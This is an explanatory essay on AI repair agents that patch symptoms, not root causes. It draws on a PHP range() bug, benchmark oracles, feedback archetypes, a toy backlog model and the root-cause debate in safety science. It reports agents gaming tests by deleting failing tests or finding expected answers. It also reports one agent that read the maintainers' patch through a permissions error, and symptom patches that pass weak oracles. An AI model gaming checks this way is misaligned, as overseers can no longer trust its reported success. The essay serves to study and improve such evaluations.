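# Symptom-patching by AI agents and how evaluations can detect it

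## What it means to patch a symptom

Symptom-patching is repair that removes a visible failure but leaves its cause in place. People have always done it, sometimes for good reasons. It now matters for AI too, because AI agents do a growing amount of repair work. An agent here is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a file editor and reacting to the results. Most of the evidence comes from software, where automated bug-hunting finds faults faster than maintainers can sort through them. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong demand for tools that produce correct patches quickly.

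### A crash in PHP

In the programming language PHP, the function `range()` builds a list of values between two endpoints, so `range(1, 3)` gives 1, 2, 3. In version 8.3, the call `range(9.9, '0')` crashed with a segmentation fault, the error that stops a program when it tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use. The first endpoint is a number and the second is a string, or text, which PHP allows. The function should have converted the string to a number. The reference site PHP.Watch explains that `range()` returns decimal numbers whenever one endpoint is a decimal, so the result should have been 9.9, 8.9 and so on down to 0.9. PHP's changelog lists the bug as GH-13094 and its fix under version 8.3.3.

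*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) uses this bug, one of 112 in its collection, to compare two patches. The paper traces the crash to a single condition in `range()`. PHP gives every type of value an internal number, called its type tag. When at least one endpoint might be a string, `range()` added the two endpoints' tags and compared the total with twice the string tag. If the total was smaller, it ran the code for numbers. Otherwise, it ran the code for strings. But a low tag and a high tag can also add up to twice the string tag, so the string code could receive a mixed pair and try to read a number as if it were text.

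One patch leaves the sum alone and adds a type check just before the string code reads its operands, so PHP raises an error if either is not a string. The maintainers' patch replaces the sum with a direct check for an endpoint that is not a string. Both patches end the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But with the first patch, `range(9.9, '0')` gives an error instead of the list it gives with the maintainers' patch.

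Le and colleagues give the crashing call as `range(9.9, [])`, where `[]` is an empty array. PHP's changelog is probably a better guide than the paper to whether that call is valid, since its *Backward Incompatible Changes* section lists arrays among the inputs that `range()` rejects by design from version 8.3. The type check is a reasonable fix if the call is invalid, because the user should then get an error message. If the call was valid, the patch only replaces the crash with an error, and the user still doesn't get the list.

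The symptom is the visible failure that prompts a repair, in this case the crash. The cause is the condition that produced it, in this case the faulty sum. A symptom patch stops the crash without correcting the sum. A genuine resolution stops every failure with the same cause and preserves intended behaviour. A sibling failure is a different failure from the same cause, such as a crash on any other mixed pair whose tags add up to the wrong total. A recurrence is the return of the reported failure or a sibling after someone has accepted the repair. The added type check probably stops the sibling crashes too, but it doesn't preserve intended behaviour, because those calls now end in an error when they should return a list in PHP.

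An oracle is the check that determines whether a repair counts as a success. In software, it usually combines several tests. One replays a proof-of-concept input, which is known to trigger the bug. Regression tests check that what worked before still works. A developer's test, which the maintainers wrote along with their own fix, shows the behaviour they intended. For GH-13094, the developer's test runs `range(9.9, '0')` and compares the output with an exact list.

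| Check | What a pass establishes | Added type check | Maintainers' patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The program still compiles | Pass | Pass |
| Proof-of-concept input | The known input no longer causes the crash | Pass | Pass |
| Regression tests | Previously tested behaviour still works | Pass | Pass |
| Developer's test | Inputs close to the bug behave as the maintainers intended | Fail | Pass |

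Le and colleagues' tests replay the proof-of-concept input and count a failure only if the vulnerability's own crash occurs, so a program that exits with an error message passes. This rule is sensible because many malformed inputs should produce an error message, but it also means that the patch that adds a type check passes.

### What a repair agent optimizes

A repair agent looks for the faulty code, writes a patch and runs the checks. If a check fails, the agent reads the error output and tries again. Wang and colleagues built an agent called Kumushi, whose patches must pass three checks: the patched program must compile, the input that originally crashed it must no longer do so, and the existing tests must pass. The run ends when a patch passes all three, or after 150 turns. Le and colleagues gave most of their agents up to 500 turns and half an hour.

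Under these rules the agent is searching for a change that passes the oracle before the budget runs out. A patch that removes the cause scores the same as one that only suppresses the crash, and the agent gains nothing by looking further after a pass. The crash site is also the easiest place to work, because the error report identifies it. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that in roughly 60% of cases the fix changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions that were active when the program failed. In the other 40% or so, an agent that searches only those functions is looking in the wrong place.

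An agent can still address causes. It may have learned good habits from human code, and its prompt can encourage them, as Kumushi's does with guidelines on the quality of fixes. "Optimizes" describes what the loop selects for, whatever the model is trying to do. Training can then repeat the selection. Le and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on runs that passed, so a symptom patch that passes becomes an example for the next model to imitate.

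### Three levels of repair

The shallowest repairs suppress one instance of the failure. The crudest of these reject the exact input that caused the crash or disable the affected feature. A guard at the crash site, such as the type check added to PHP, covers more inputs but still acts where the failure appears.

A deeper repair removes a cause. Wang and colleagues call a patch a root-cause fix when it corrects the faulty invariant (a condition the rest of the program relies on) at its source. In the PHP case, the condition is that only strings reach the string code. How far back the source lies is partly a matter of choice. A different `range()` crash, reported on PHP's bug tracker, began with a step of about 1.4 × 10²⁰. The step passed a test that it was greater than zero, became 0 when the program converted it to a fixed-size integer, and was then used as a divisor. An engineer could block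 the division, repeat the test after the conversion, or stop converting such steps to integers. Each option intervenes earlier than the one before, and reasonable people could disagree about which is the first to remove the cause.

The deepest repairs revise the description of the problem. PHP's `range()` function also got this kind of repair. Before version 8.3, it accepted almost any input. Given two arrays, `range([5], [8])` returned a list containing only the number 1, and `range("9", "A")` counted from 9 down to 0. PHP's *Define proper semantics for range() function* set out which inputs the function should accept and what it should do with them, rather than treating each odd result as a separate bug. It analyzed around 450 calls to `range()` in a thousand popular packages to see how people used the function. In June 2023, contributors approved the new rules by 20 votes to 0.

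Those rules determine which patch for GH-13094 is right, and nobody could have worked out what they should be by studying the old code. If the vote had favoured refusing mixed endpoints, the added type check would have given the intended result and the maintainers' patch would have been wrong. Whether a change is a symptom patch therefore depends on what the software is meant to do as well as on the code.

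Misframing is a wrong account of what the problem is, which leads to repairs that don't fix the real one. Suppose a library's members complain that they never get reminders about overdue books. The reminders are going to old addresses that members no longer read, because the library's website saves new addresses in one table and the reminder program reads from another. The librarian, however, asks an agent to stop the mail server from losing reminders. The agent adds automatic retries, then moves to a more reliable mail service, then rewords the message to get past spam filters. Each change may be a sound improvement, and the delivery log shows no failures, but the complaints continue. To find the cause, the agent would have to question whether the mail server was losing reminders at all, because further work on mail delivery would not reveal it.

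### Cheating, incomplete fixes and stopgaps

An agent cheats when it games the check, for example by deleting a failing test or searching for the expected answer. Agents often have the opportunity to do this. Le and colleagues found several benchmarks that run a project's tests on files the agent could edit. A symptom patch, by contrast, can be an honest attempt by an agent that mistook the crash for the whole problem. An agent can also produce a good repair when the test is compromised. In one run, on a crash in PHP's debugger, a permissions error let the agent read a folder that contained the maintainers' patch, and the agent's edits matched that patch exactly. The researchers had told the agent to consult the folder for build instructions, so it is hard to call this deliberate. The repair was as good as the maintainers', but it was not evidence of the agent's skill.

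A patch that detects the test input and rejects it is hard to judge, because the code is identical whether the agent meant to fool the check or misunderstood the bug.

An incomplete fix addresses the cause but misses part of it. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) gives examples from widely used Python software, including an incomplete fix to PyYAML, a library for reading data files, that later let attackers run their own code. PHP's changelog includes a 2024 cookie vulnerability that the maintainers attributed to a partial fix of one from 2022. To a user, an incomplete fix and a symptom patch look alike, since in both cases the reported failure stops and another with the same cause may appear later. They differ in how much of the cause the change addressed, which is a matter of degree, so careful reviewers will sometimes disagree about how to classify a fix.

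A stopgap can consist of the same code as a symptom patch and differ only in what its author says about it. In another report on PHP's bug tracker, `range()` crashed when someone asked for steps of 0.01 starting from the lowest whole number PHP can hold. At that size, adding 0.01 changes nothing in the computer's arithmetic, so the loop never reached its end. The attached patch capped the number of passes through the loop. Its author wrote that this stopped the crash but did not give an accurate result, so readers of the report know what remains to be done.

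A temporary repair is often the right choice when it is openly acknowledged as temporary. If a failure causes harm every hour and its cause will take days to find, the operator should restart the server now and file a ticket to investigate the cause later. An agent can do the same, provided it files the ticket. A test oracle that checks only the code will record a pass whether or not the agent filed one.

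### What one pass leaves open

An overseer who knows only that a patch passed its tests cannot tell whether it fixed the underlying bug or only a symptom. More testing reduces this uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it. Wang and colleagues used unusually demanding checks to test patches from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Besides replaying the crash and running the existing tests, they spent 12 hours on each bug mutating the crashing input to find variants that still crashed the patched program. Codex produced 153 patches that passed all these checks. Raters with research experience in software security then examined each patch and judged 34 to be symptom fixes.

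A developer's test catches some of what these checks miss, as in GH-13094. But it covers only what the maintainers thought to test, and maintainers patch symptoms too. For that reason, Wang and colleagues let their raters consult the developers' patches but did not treat them as the correct answer. A test also reflects any mistake its writers made in framing the problem. The library's delivery log was already clean before the agent made its first change.

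## Feedback models of why quick fixes repeat

A single symptom patch may do little harm, but an agent that maintains the same program for months will keep meeting failures from the causes it left unfixed, and it will have to work around its own earlier patches. System dynamics, a method of modelling how quantities change over time, helps explain why this pattern is hard to escape. Most of the relevant models describe companies and hospitals, so they need checking before anyone applies them to AI agents.

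### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of faults in a program. Flows are the rates at which it rises and falls. If developers introduce five faults a week and remove three, the stock grows by two a week.

A feedback loop is a chain of effects that leads back to its starting point. Marais and Leveson distinguish two kinds in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*. A balancing loop pushes a quantity back towards a target, as a thermostat does with temperature. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when interest on a debt adds to the debt. Modellers tell them apart by marking each causal link with a plus if the effect rises when the cause rises, or a minus if the effect falls. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and any other loop is reinforcing.

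Delays make feedback loops harder to manage. Marais and Leveson give the example of a ship that responds slowly to its rudder. A helmsman who mistakes the slow response for no response turns the rudder further, and the ship then swings too far the other way.

A repair agent's work forms a balancing loop. A failing test leads the agent to edit the code, and the edit reduces the number of failing tests. The loop stops when the agent reaches its target of zero visible failures, even if there are as many underlying causes as before.

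### Two patterns of quick fix

Modellers use the word "archetype" for a small arrangement of loops that turns up in many settings. Two well-known archetypes describe quick fixes.

In the "fixes that fail" pattern, a problem prompts a quick fix that reduces it, forming a balancing loop. But the fix also has a side effect that brings the problem back after a delay and prompts more of the same fix, forming a reinforcing loop. The Systems Thinker's *Fixes that Fail* gives the example of a company with slumping sales. A marketing promotion lifts sales but diverts attention from an ageing product line, so sales slump again later, often more badly.

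Something similar can happen in software. Suppose a program fails because a server answers slowly, and an agent makes the program repeat any request that gets no answer within a second. The failures stop, but the repeated requests add to the server's load. When traffic grows, the server slows further and the program repeats even more requests.

"Shifting the burden" adds a lasting solution that competes with the quick fix. The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* describes an insurance company's branch office that receives a claim too complex for its staff. The central office sends experts, who settle it. Training the local staff would also work but would take longer and cost more. Because the experts keep coming, the branch never does the training, and its most talented people leave for jobs where they can handle complex claims themselves. The branch then needs the experts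 more often. More expert help means less local skill, and less local skill means more unsettled claims. These two links each have a minus sign, so the loop is reinforcing.

Karim Chichakly's *Shifting the Burden* (isee systems, 2010) corrects the usual diagram of the archetype of that name, which leaves out the underlying problem and shows the quick fix and the lasting solution both acting directly on the symptom. In Chichakly's version, an underlying problem produces the symptom. The quick fix reduces only the symptom, while the lasting solution reduces the problem. The quick fix also weakens people's desire or ability to apply the lasting solution, so a patch can do damage even if it doesn't make the underlying problem worse.

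### Patches that hide the evidence

Marais and Leveson apply this archetype to accidents under the name "Fixing Symptoms Rather Than Root Causes", a term that some safety researchers dispute. An organisation responds to an accident in a way that makes the same accident less likely. Because the response appears to work, there is less pressure to look for deeper conditions. Those conditions later produce a different accident, and the organisation responds to that one too. For example, investigators might trace an aircraft's rudder failure to poor maintenance and recommend better rudder procedures. If mechanics did the job badly because managers were pressing them to work faster, the same pressure could spoil their work on any other part of the aircraft.

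In that account, someone could find the deeper condition if they looked. Marais and Leveson also describe a worse case, in which nobody yet knows the cause and the patches make it harder to find. A driver who unconsciously corrects for misaligned steering may never notice that anything is wrong. Marais and Leveson therefore recommend identifying the fixes already in place before trying to understand the symptoms. For an agent working on unfamiliar code, that would mean looking for automatic retries, default values and error handlers that might be hiding a fault.

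In another example, a safeguard and a misleading check combined. An Air Force system had a relief valve to prevent pressure build-up and a second valve in case the first failed. An operator sent the command to open the first valve, saw the indicator lights come on, and so left the second valve closed. The first valve had not opened, and the system exploded. Investigators found that the light's circuit detected only whether power had reached the valve. The engineers had felt no need to examine the wiring because they trusted the backup.

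Some patches leave less evidence of the underlying bug than others. The type check added to PHP's `range()` function at least produces an error message, which a user who expected a list can report. If the patch had returned an empty list instead, the user might have noticed only a wrong total weeks later, with nothing to connect it to `range()`.

People can hide evidence too. *When Problem-Solving Undermines Safety* (Filippo, 2024) discusses a business jet that came too close to an airliner over France in 2022 because faulty instruments gave the wrong altitude. The operator's maintenance controller said its pilots were under enormous pressure and did not always record faults in the technical log. When pilots work around a fault without recording it, the people who could repair it don't learn about it.

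### The capability trap

Patching also competes with prevention for time. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) models this competition, drawing on more than a dozen case studies of companies. It treats capability, roughly the useful output from an hour of work, as a stock that grows through maintenance, training and tracing defects to their source, and shrinks through wear, outdated procedures and neglect. Total output is hours worked multiplied by capability.

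When output falls short of the target, managers can respond in two main ways. In the "work harder" loop, they press people to spend more time on production, and output rises at once. In the "work smarter" loop, they press people to spend more time on improvement, which raises capability and eventually output. This takes a few months for a simple machine process and can take several years for a complex one such as product development. Both loops are balancing because they close the gap between output and the target.

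People eventually run out of extra hours and then close the gap by skipping improvement work, which Repenning and Sterman call the "shortcuts" loop. The shortcut works for a while because capability doesn't fall as soon as maintenance stops.

The fourth loop, "reinvestment", is reinforcing. When capability rises, people meet their targets more easily and have more time for improvement, which raises capability further. The loop also amplifies a fall in capability, because people then need more hours to meet the same targets and spend less time on improvement. The capability trap occurs when shortcuts bring quick relief but start this decline.

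Repenning and Sterman ran two simulations from the same starting point. In one, people spent more time on production, and output rose immediately, then declined as capability eroded, ending below where it began. In the other, they spent more time on improvement, and output dipped at first because they were producing for fewer hours, then settled at a permanently higher level. The published curves have no numbers, so they show the direction of these changes but not their size.

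Managers may not learn from this experience because the early results mislead them. Repenning and Sterman imagine a team that needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Under pressure, people find two hours by cutting breaks and four by cutting time spent on improvement. The managers see a six-hour gain and conclude that people had been slacking, so they overestimate the effect of their pressure by a factor of three. When capability falls months later, they apply more pressure.

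Some companies have escaped this cycle. In 1991, the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than industry leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its equipment was available less of the time. A team there developed a simulation game that let employees experience the delayed effects of neglecting maintenance. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, although the plants that joined may already have been keener to improve.

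BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58. One team there spent two weeks and $5,000 on a fix its members had known how to make for eight years, which stopped the wasteful burning of butane and saved $1.5 million a year.

### Hospital nurses who fix and move on

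Tucker and Edmondson (2003) describe the same habit among nurses in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*. They observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. Of these, 166 were obstacles to the nurses' work, such as missing medication or broken equipment, and the rest were errors.

In 93% of the cases where nurses met an obstacle, they did only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient. Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem-solving. Second-order problem-solving also tries to address the cause. Only 7% of responses qualified as second-order, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted any attempt to draw attention to the problem.

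For example, a nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit to help colleagues as well, which may have left that unit short. In a rare second-order response, a nurse returned a specialised bed that a colleague from intensive care had left behind, and telephoned the colleague's manager to explain the mistake so that it wouldn't happen again.

The nurses were experienced and often stayed late without pay, so laziness is a poor explanation for their quick fixes. Hospitals staffed their units tightly, and nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to preventable failures. Most of the nurses interviewed thought their managers expected them to cope alone. Many also found it satisfying to work around an obstacle. In a Harvard Gazette account of the research (2002), Tucker said that nurses put everything into the individual patient and had nothing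 left for questions such as why so many security tags were falling off infants.

Tucker and Edmondson describe this as a fix that fails. Workarounds keep care going, but they take time, wear nurses out and leave the causes in place. The study is good evidence that nurses habitually work around problems, but weaker evidence that the habit makes things worse over the years, because the researchers did not track whether failures became more common. They also chose most of the hospitals for their reputation for good nursing, and about a third of the observation time came from a single intensive care unit. The sample is therefore unrepresentative, though it suggests that even well-regarded hospitals rely on workarounds.

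### A toy model with a tipping point

If patching both takes time and creates new work, a small difference at the start can decide whether a backlog shrinks or grows. *Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) shows this in a simulated company that launches one product a year. Its developers divide their time between finishing this year's product and planning next year's. Finishing takes priority, and poor planning leads to more design faults a year later. If the company completes 60% of its planning one year, it completes about 75% the next year and almost all of it the year after. If it completes 40%, it completes about 25% the next year and keeps declining. Starting from full planning, the company recovers from a single year with 20% extra work but never recovers from one with 25% extra.

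The following toy model applies the idea to a repair agent. It is the author's own, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and it does not estimate how real agents perform. It has four rules:

- Each hidden cause produces one failure per period.
- The agent has 10 hours per period.
- A patch takes 1 hour, clears one failure for that period and adds an average of 0.1 new causes.
- Removing a cause takes 3 hours and prevents its failures from the next period onwards.

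Suppose the agent patches first and spends any spare time removing causes. If there are C causes, it spends C hours on patches, which add 0.1 × C new causes. It has 10 − C hours left, enough to remove (10 − C)/3 causes. The two amounts are equal when 1.3 × C = 10, so the tipping point is 10/1.3, or about 7.7 causes. The agent removes causes faster than it adds them when there are fewer than that, and the backlog grows when there are more.

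The table shows the number of causes at the start of each period and then the percentage of failures the agent clears. The last column shows an agent that spends its first 6 hours on causes and the other 4 on patches, leaving any unneeded time unused.

| Period | Patches first, from 7 causes | Patches first, from 8 causes | Causes first, from 8 causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 (100%) | 8.0 (100%) | 8.0 (50%) |
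| 2 | 6.7 (100%) | 8.1 (100%) | 6.4 (63%) |
| 3 | 6.3 (100%) | 8.3 (100%) | 4.8 (83%) |
| 4 | 5.7 (100%) | 8.6 (100%) | 3.2 (100%) |
| 5 | 4.8 (100%) | 9.0 (100%) | 1.5 (100%) |
| 6 | 3.5 (100%) | 9.6 (100%) | 0.2 (100%) |
| 7 | 1.7 (100%) | 10.4 (97%) | Almost 0 (100%) |
| 8 | 0 | 11.4 (88%) | Almost 0 (100%) |

Two of the agents patch symptoms first, and both have perfect scores for six periods, so an overseer who sees only the percentages cannot tell which one is solving its problem and which is losing control of it. The agent that works on causes first looks much worse until the fourth period, so an evaluation that stopped after three periods would rank it last.

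By the end of the tenth period, the agent that started with 8 causes and patched first has left more failures uncleared in total than the agent that worked on causes first. It could still switch to spending 6 hours on causes, but waiting lowers the percentage of failures it would clear after the switch. That percentage would drop to 39% if it switched at the start of the seventh period, compared with 50% if it had switched at the beginning. An overseer who didn't expect this drop might well tell it to go back to patching.

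Patching first can work. With 7 causes, it clears every failure and eventually removes every cause. With 20 hours per period, the tipping point would rise to about 15 causes. In general, the tipping point is H / (p + rn), where H is the hours per period, p is the hours a patch takes, r is the hours it takes to remove a cause, and n is the number of new causes each patch adds.

Real patches usually stay in the code, so the assumption that a patch lasts only one period makes sense only if each cause keeps producing new sibling failures and each patch stops just one of them. The assumption matters because if a patch silenced its cause for good, 8 patches would add 0.8 causes, patches for those would add 0.08, and the work would soon run out. The type check in PHP is closer to this case, so its main harm is not a growing list of crashes.

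### When the target is wrong

The toy model also assumes that an agent with enough time will recognise a cause when it sees one, which may not hold if the agent has misframed the problem. One way to think about this is the distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (Argyris, 1982). A thermostat set to 68°F turns the heating on and off to hold that temperature. This is single-loop learning, because it only corrects deviations from the setting. Double-loop learning would also involve asking whether 68°F was the right setting.

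Argyris tells of a newspaper whose senior managers treated each other as rivals. Most of them thought a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the rivalry. A year after they introduced both, some errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones were hidden inside the financial system. Even the managers who had most opposed confronting the rivalry admitted that the system had made it harder to deal with. This is one consultant's account of a single client, so it illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

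The agent in the library example is also limited to single-loop learning, and more time to work on mail delivery would not change that.

The maintainers' patch for `range(9.9, '0')` removed the cause of the problem without questioning how `range()` should behave, so in Argyris's terms it was single-loop. The earlier vote on PHP's rules for `range()` was double-loop because it reconsidered the intended behavior.

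An agent that changes its own target without asking may do something its user never wanted, and it could use the same freedom to choose an easier target. Usually, the agent should instead tell the user why the target looks wrong and let them decide.

### How much weight the archetypes can bear

Archetypes are mostly qualitative, and it is easy to find one that fits after the fact. Whenever a failure returns, someone can describe the earlier repair as a fix that failed. But the later failure may have had an unrelated cause, and bug reports may have risen because people started looking harder for faults rather than because earlier patches made things worse.

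The research behind the capability trap has a related limitation. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, based their theory on two improvement programmes at a US carmaker. They chose one that had succeeded dramatically and one that had largely failed, and interviewed people after both had finished. They then drew causal diagrams that could explain both outcomes. Their precautions included checking the interviews against company records and each causal link against earlier research. But because they built the theory to explain outcomes they already knew, it still needs testing on other cases.

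Chichakly doubts that the "shifting the burden" diagram is meant to be simulated as a whole. It doesn't show whether the problem is a stock or a flow, or how people choose between a quick fix and a lasting one. To simulate it, Chichakly built two models of someone who takes home $2,000 a month and spends $3,000. In one, the person always borrows, and owes more than $35,000 on credit cards after 30 months. In the other, the person brings spending under control but still has to borrow while making the change. Neither model explains how people choose between the two fixes, because Chichakly set the choice in advance. He concludes that a quick fix is sometimes necessary to allow time for a lasting one.

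The toy model has the same weakness. It shows what follows if an agent patches first, but not whether real agents do so.

### Which links carry over to agents

The human studies rely on causes such as fatigue and office politics that may have no counterpart in an AI agent. Studies of nurses or factory workers cannot show which of these causal links apply to agents, so the comparisons below still need evidence.

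| Link in human organisations | Nearest equivalent for agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Work pressure leaves no time for causes | A limit on turns or hours | Only if the agent would otherwise keep investigating |
| Harm appears after a delay | The run ends before a sibling failure appears | Yes |
| Earlier shortcuts make later work harder | Later runs inherit the patched code | Yes, if patches add complexity or hide evidence |
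| Companies promote people who rescue troubled projects | Developers train models on runs that passed | Yes, if the oracle accepts symptom patches |
| Skills fade through lack of practice | The model doesn't change while it works | Not for the agent, but perhaps for people who rely on it |
| Repeated workarounds exhaust people | None known | No |

Time pressure explains quick fixes less well for agents than for nurses. A nurse might investigate a missing delivery on a quieter shift, but many repair agents, including Wang and colleagues' agent, stop as soon as a patch passes, even if most of their budget remains. In the toy model, an agent that never spent its spare time on causes would have no tipping point. Its backlog would grow by 10% per period from any starting point while it could still clear every failure. Starting with 7 causes, it would clear every failure for four periods and fall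 short in the fifth. A larger budget would only postpone the shortfall, since the agent would still need a reason to keep working after the test passed.

Inherited code is probably the closest match. Repenning and Sterman describe engineers who finished projects faster by not documenting their work, which left their colleagues without designs they could reuse. An agent's next run may begin with no memory of the last one, so the reason for a patch is lost unless the agent wrote it down. Nurses' workarounds often leave no trace, but an operator can keep a complete record of what an agent did and have someone, or another agent, look for repeated repairs. The delay matters less if the operator does this routinely.

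The same tipping behaviour might arise within one long job. Ford, of Texas A&M University, extended the earlier models from a series of projects to a single project in which rework overwhelms progress. An agent that spends hours on a task in a single run could in principle face this problem if its early edits created enough new errors.

Companies that fall into the capability trap tend to promote people who save troubled projects, and those people then favor others like themselves. Developers may repeat this selection more directly in AI models through training. Incentives to report problems also matter. Marais and Leveson cite a US program that gave pilots immunity from prosecution if they reported near-collisions. Reports tripled, then fell to about a sixth when the authorities withdrew the immunity. An agent doesn't fear prosecution, but if the oracle gives no credit for reporting an unresolved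 cause, training on the results won't encourage the model to report one.

Loss of skill applies mainly to the people who work with the agent. Chichakly describes a version of "shifting the burden" in which a helper solves each new problem, so the people being helped never learn to solve problems themselves. If agents handle every routine failure, maintainers may get less practice at tracing causes and become less able to judge whether an agent's patch is sound. That would remove one of the main safeguards against symptom patches. But maintainers might also have more time to study difficult failures.

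The effect of an agent's patches depends largely on how many new faults they add, directly or by making later work harder. We cannot get this number from the human studies. If it is close to zero, unresolved causes would remain a nuisance, but patching would not make the backlog grow. Experiments that give agents a series of tasks on their own earlier code can measure whether the work gets worse over time.

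## The dispute over root causes in safety science

Calling a change a symptom patch assumes that the failure had an underlying cause that a better repair would have removed. Safety researchers disagree about whether accidents have causes of this kind. Leveson writes in *Safety-III* that there is no such thing as a root cause, even though she co-wrote the paper that described the "fixing symptoms" archetype. Other specialists defend the search for causes and think the critics have misunderstood it. The dispute matters when grading an agent on whether it found the root cause, because the grader needs something definite to check.

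### How a root-cause analysis works

Root-cause analysis is a family of methods for tracing an incident to the causes thought to underlie it. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure in hospitals. After a serious incident, the hospital brings together a team, ideally with both clinical staff and risk specialists. The team reconstructs events from medical records, staff rotas and interviews, works out why they happened and writes an action plan. The team has 60 days to do this in the UK and 45 in the US.

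One of the most widely taught techniques is "five whys", which comes from the carmaker Toyota. The investigator asks why the incident happened, then asks why about the answer, and treats the fifth answer as the root cause. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, gives the example of a hospital patient who received medicine meant for someone else:

1. Why did it happen? Nobody checked the patient's wristband.
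2. Why not? The wristband was missing.
3. Why? The ward's wristband printer was broken.
4. Why? A label had jammed in it.
5. Why? The printer had a poor design.

On this account, the hospital needs a better printer. An investigator who asked only one question might have just told the nurse to be careful, which would probably have been less useful. Card accepts that the technique is good for teaching people to look beyond the first explanation, but wants hospitals to stop using it to investigate accidents.

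### The case against root causes

The simplest objection is that accidents rarely have only one cause. A fuller diagram of the wristband incident shows more than 75 causes and contributing factors on 30 separate paths. Card points out that another team could have started with two patients with similar names sharing a room. Staff couldn't rearrange the beds because a norovirus outbreak had left too few nurses, and the virus had spread because people skipped time-consuming hygiene measures in a culture of "just get the job done". Both chains are accurate, but one leads to a new printer and the other to a change in how the whole hospital works.

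Another difficulty is that nothing in the accident marks where the chain of causes ends. The printer's poor design must have had causes too. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, observes that finding an accident's causes depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule", a practical decision about when to stop looking. In *The infinite hows*, an essay published by O'Reilly, the software engineer John Allspaw quotes Leveson's list of common reasons for stopping. The investigator may have reached a familiar type of event or one that somebody can do something about, the information may have run out, or the next step back may embarrass the organisation. Peerally and colleagues warn that hospital teams may settle on a cause that suits everyone and leave out those the hospital feels unable to fix. Erik Hollnagel, in *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, draws on Nietzsche to add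 that a familiar explanation relieves the discomfort of not knowing, so people tend to accept the first one they find.

Investigators also tend to find the kind of cause they look for. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. Each rested on assumptions about how accidents happen, and these shaped which causes investigators found. Those causes became the problems that organisations tried to fix. *Learning from safety science* (Ebert, Schaltegger and colleagues, 2023) applies the same point to cyberattacks. An investigator who looks for a technical cause will probably recommend a technical fix, while one with a background in sociology might blame the organisation's culture for the same incident.

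Allspaw gives an example from running websites. A server fails because an engineer used an obscure part of the system in the wrong way, and investigators who keep asking why end up blaming the manager for not training new engineers thoroughly. Allspaw would rather ask how the engineer went about the work, which tests made them confident in the code and what trade-offs they had made. The answers might show that the code was too easy to release by accident, which better training would not change.

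Some critics go further. Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's view that a cause is "something we construct, not find". This could mean only that investigators choose which of many real causes to report, and Card's two chains are good evidence for that. The stronger claim that the causes themselves are inventions is harder to defend, since the label jammed whether or not anyone investigated it. But even the weaker claim is a problem for a grader, because two careful investigators could name different root causes and both be right.

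A chain of whys can also reach a real cause and still produce a bad repair. Trainers often use the story of a monument in Washington that was deteriorating because of frequent cleaning. In the version Card considers accurate, the monument was the Lincoln Memorial, and it needed cleaning because swarms of midges, attracted by its lights at sunset, flew into the walls. A consultant suggested turning the lights on an hour later. This reduced the number of midges by about 85%, but it didn't take account of what visitors wanted from the memorial. Tourists who had travelled hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day, and the lights went back on.

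### Leveson's alternative: failures of control

Leveson proposes that investigators instead ask why the existing controls did not prevent the accident. Controls include equipment design, procedures, supervision and regulation. Organisations use them to try to avoid hazards, which in this approach are states that can lead to harm, such as a patient being about to receive the wrong medicine. Investigators look at how the parts of the system affected one another, including through feedback loops, and don't assume that events formed a single chain.

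Leveson describes a real case in which a nurse did not give a patient a medicine needed before surgery. A traditional analysis would treat the nurse's omission as the root cause. But the nurse had never given that medicine before similar operations, and leaving it out had caused no harm. This operation was new to the hospital, and nobody had told the nurse that it required the medicine. The usual conversation between doctor and nurse before surgery didn't cover it, the electronic record didn't specify who should give it, and everyone involved thought someone else was giving it. Investigators used Leveson's approach only after the third such incident. Their findings pointed to changes in communication, record design and how the hospital introduced new procedures.

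The approach also ranks repairs. The best is to design the hazard out, the next best is to make it less frequent, and the third is to limit the harm it does. For example, hospital staff sometimes connect a tube carrying food or oxygen to the wrong line. A policy can make this mistake rarer, but connectors that don't fit each other make it impossible.

This approach is a better guide to the nurse's case than a chain that ends with the nurse. Investigators still have to decide how much of the surrounding system to include, however. They could have stopped at the hospital, or continued to the company that designed the electronic record and the agency that regulates it. The approach makes them less likely to stop too early, but two teams could still draw the boundary in different places.

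### Replies from the defenders

Many practitioners do not recognise their method in the critics' description. Robert Latino, who ran a company that sells root-cause software and training, makes this objection in *Is System's Thinking Critical to Root Cause Analysis's (RCA) Success?* (updated 2022). His method looks for three kinds of root. Physical roots are the observable failures, such as a broken part. Human roots are the decisions that led to those failures. Latent roots are the conditions that made the decisions seem sensible at the time, such as poor training or pressure to meet production targets. In Latino's view, an investigation that ends with a broken part or a blamed worker is not a root-cause analysis. He struggles to find any real disagreement between his method and what Dekker and Leveson recommend.

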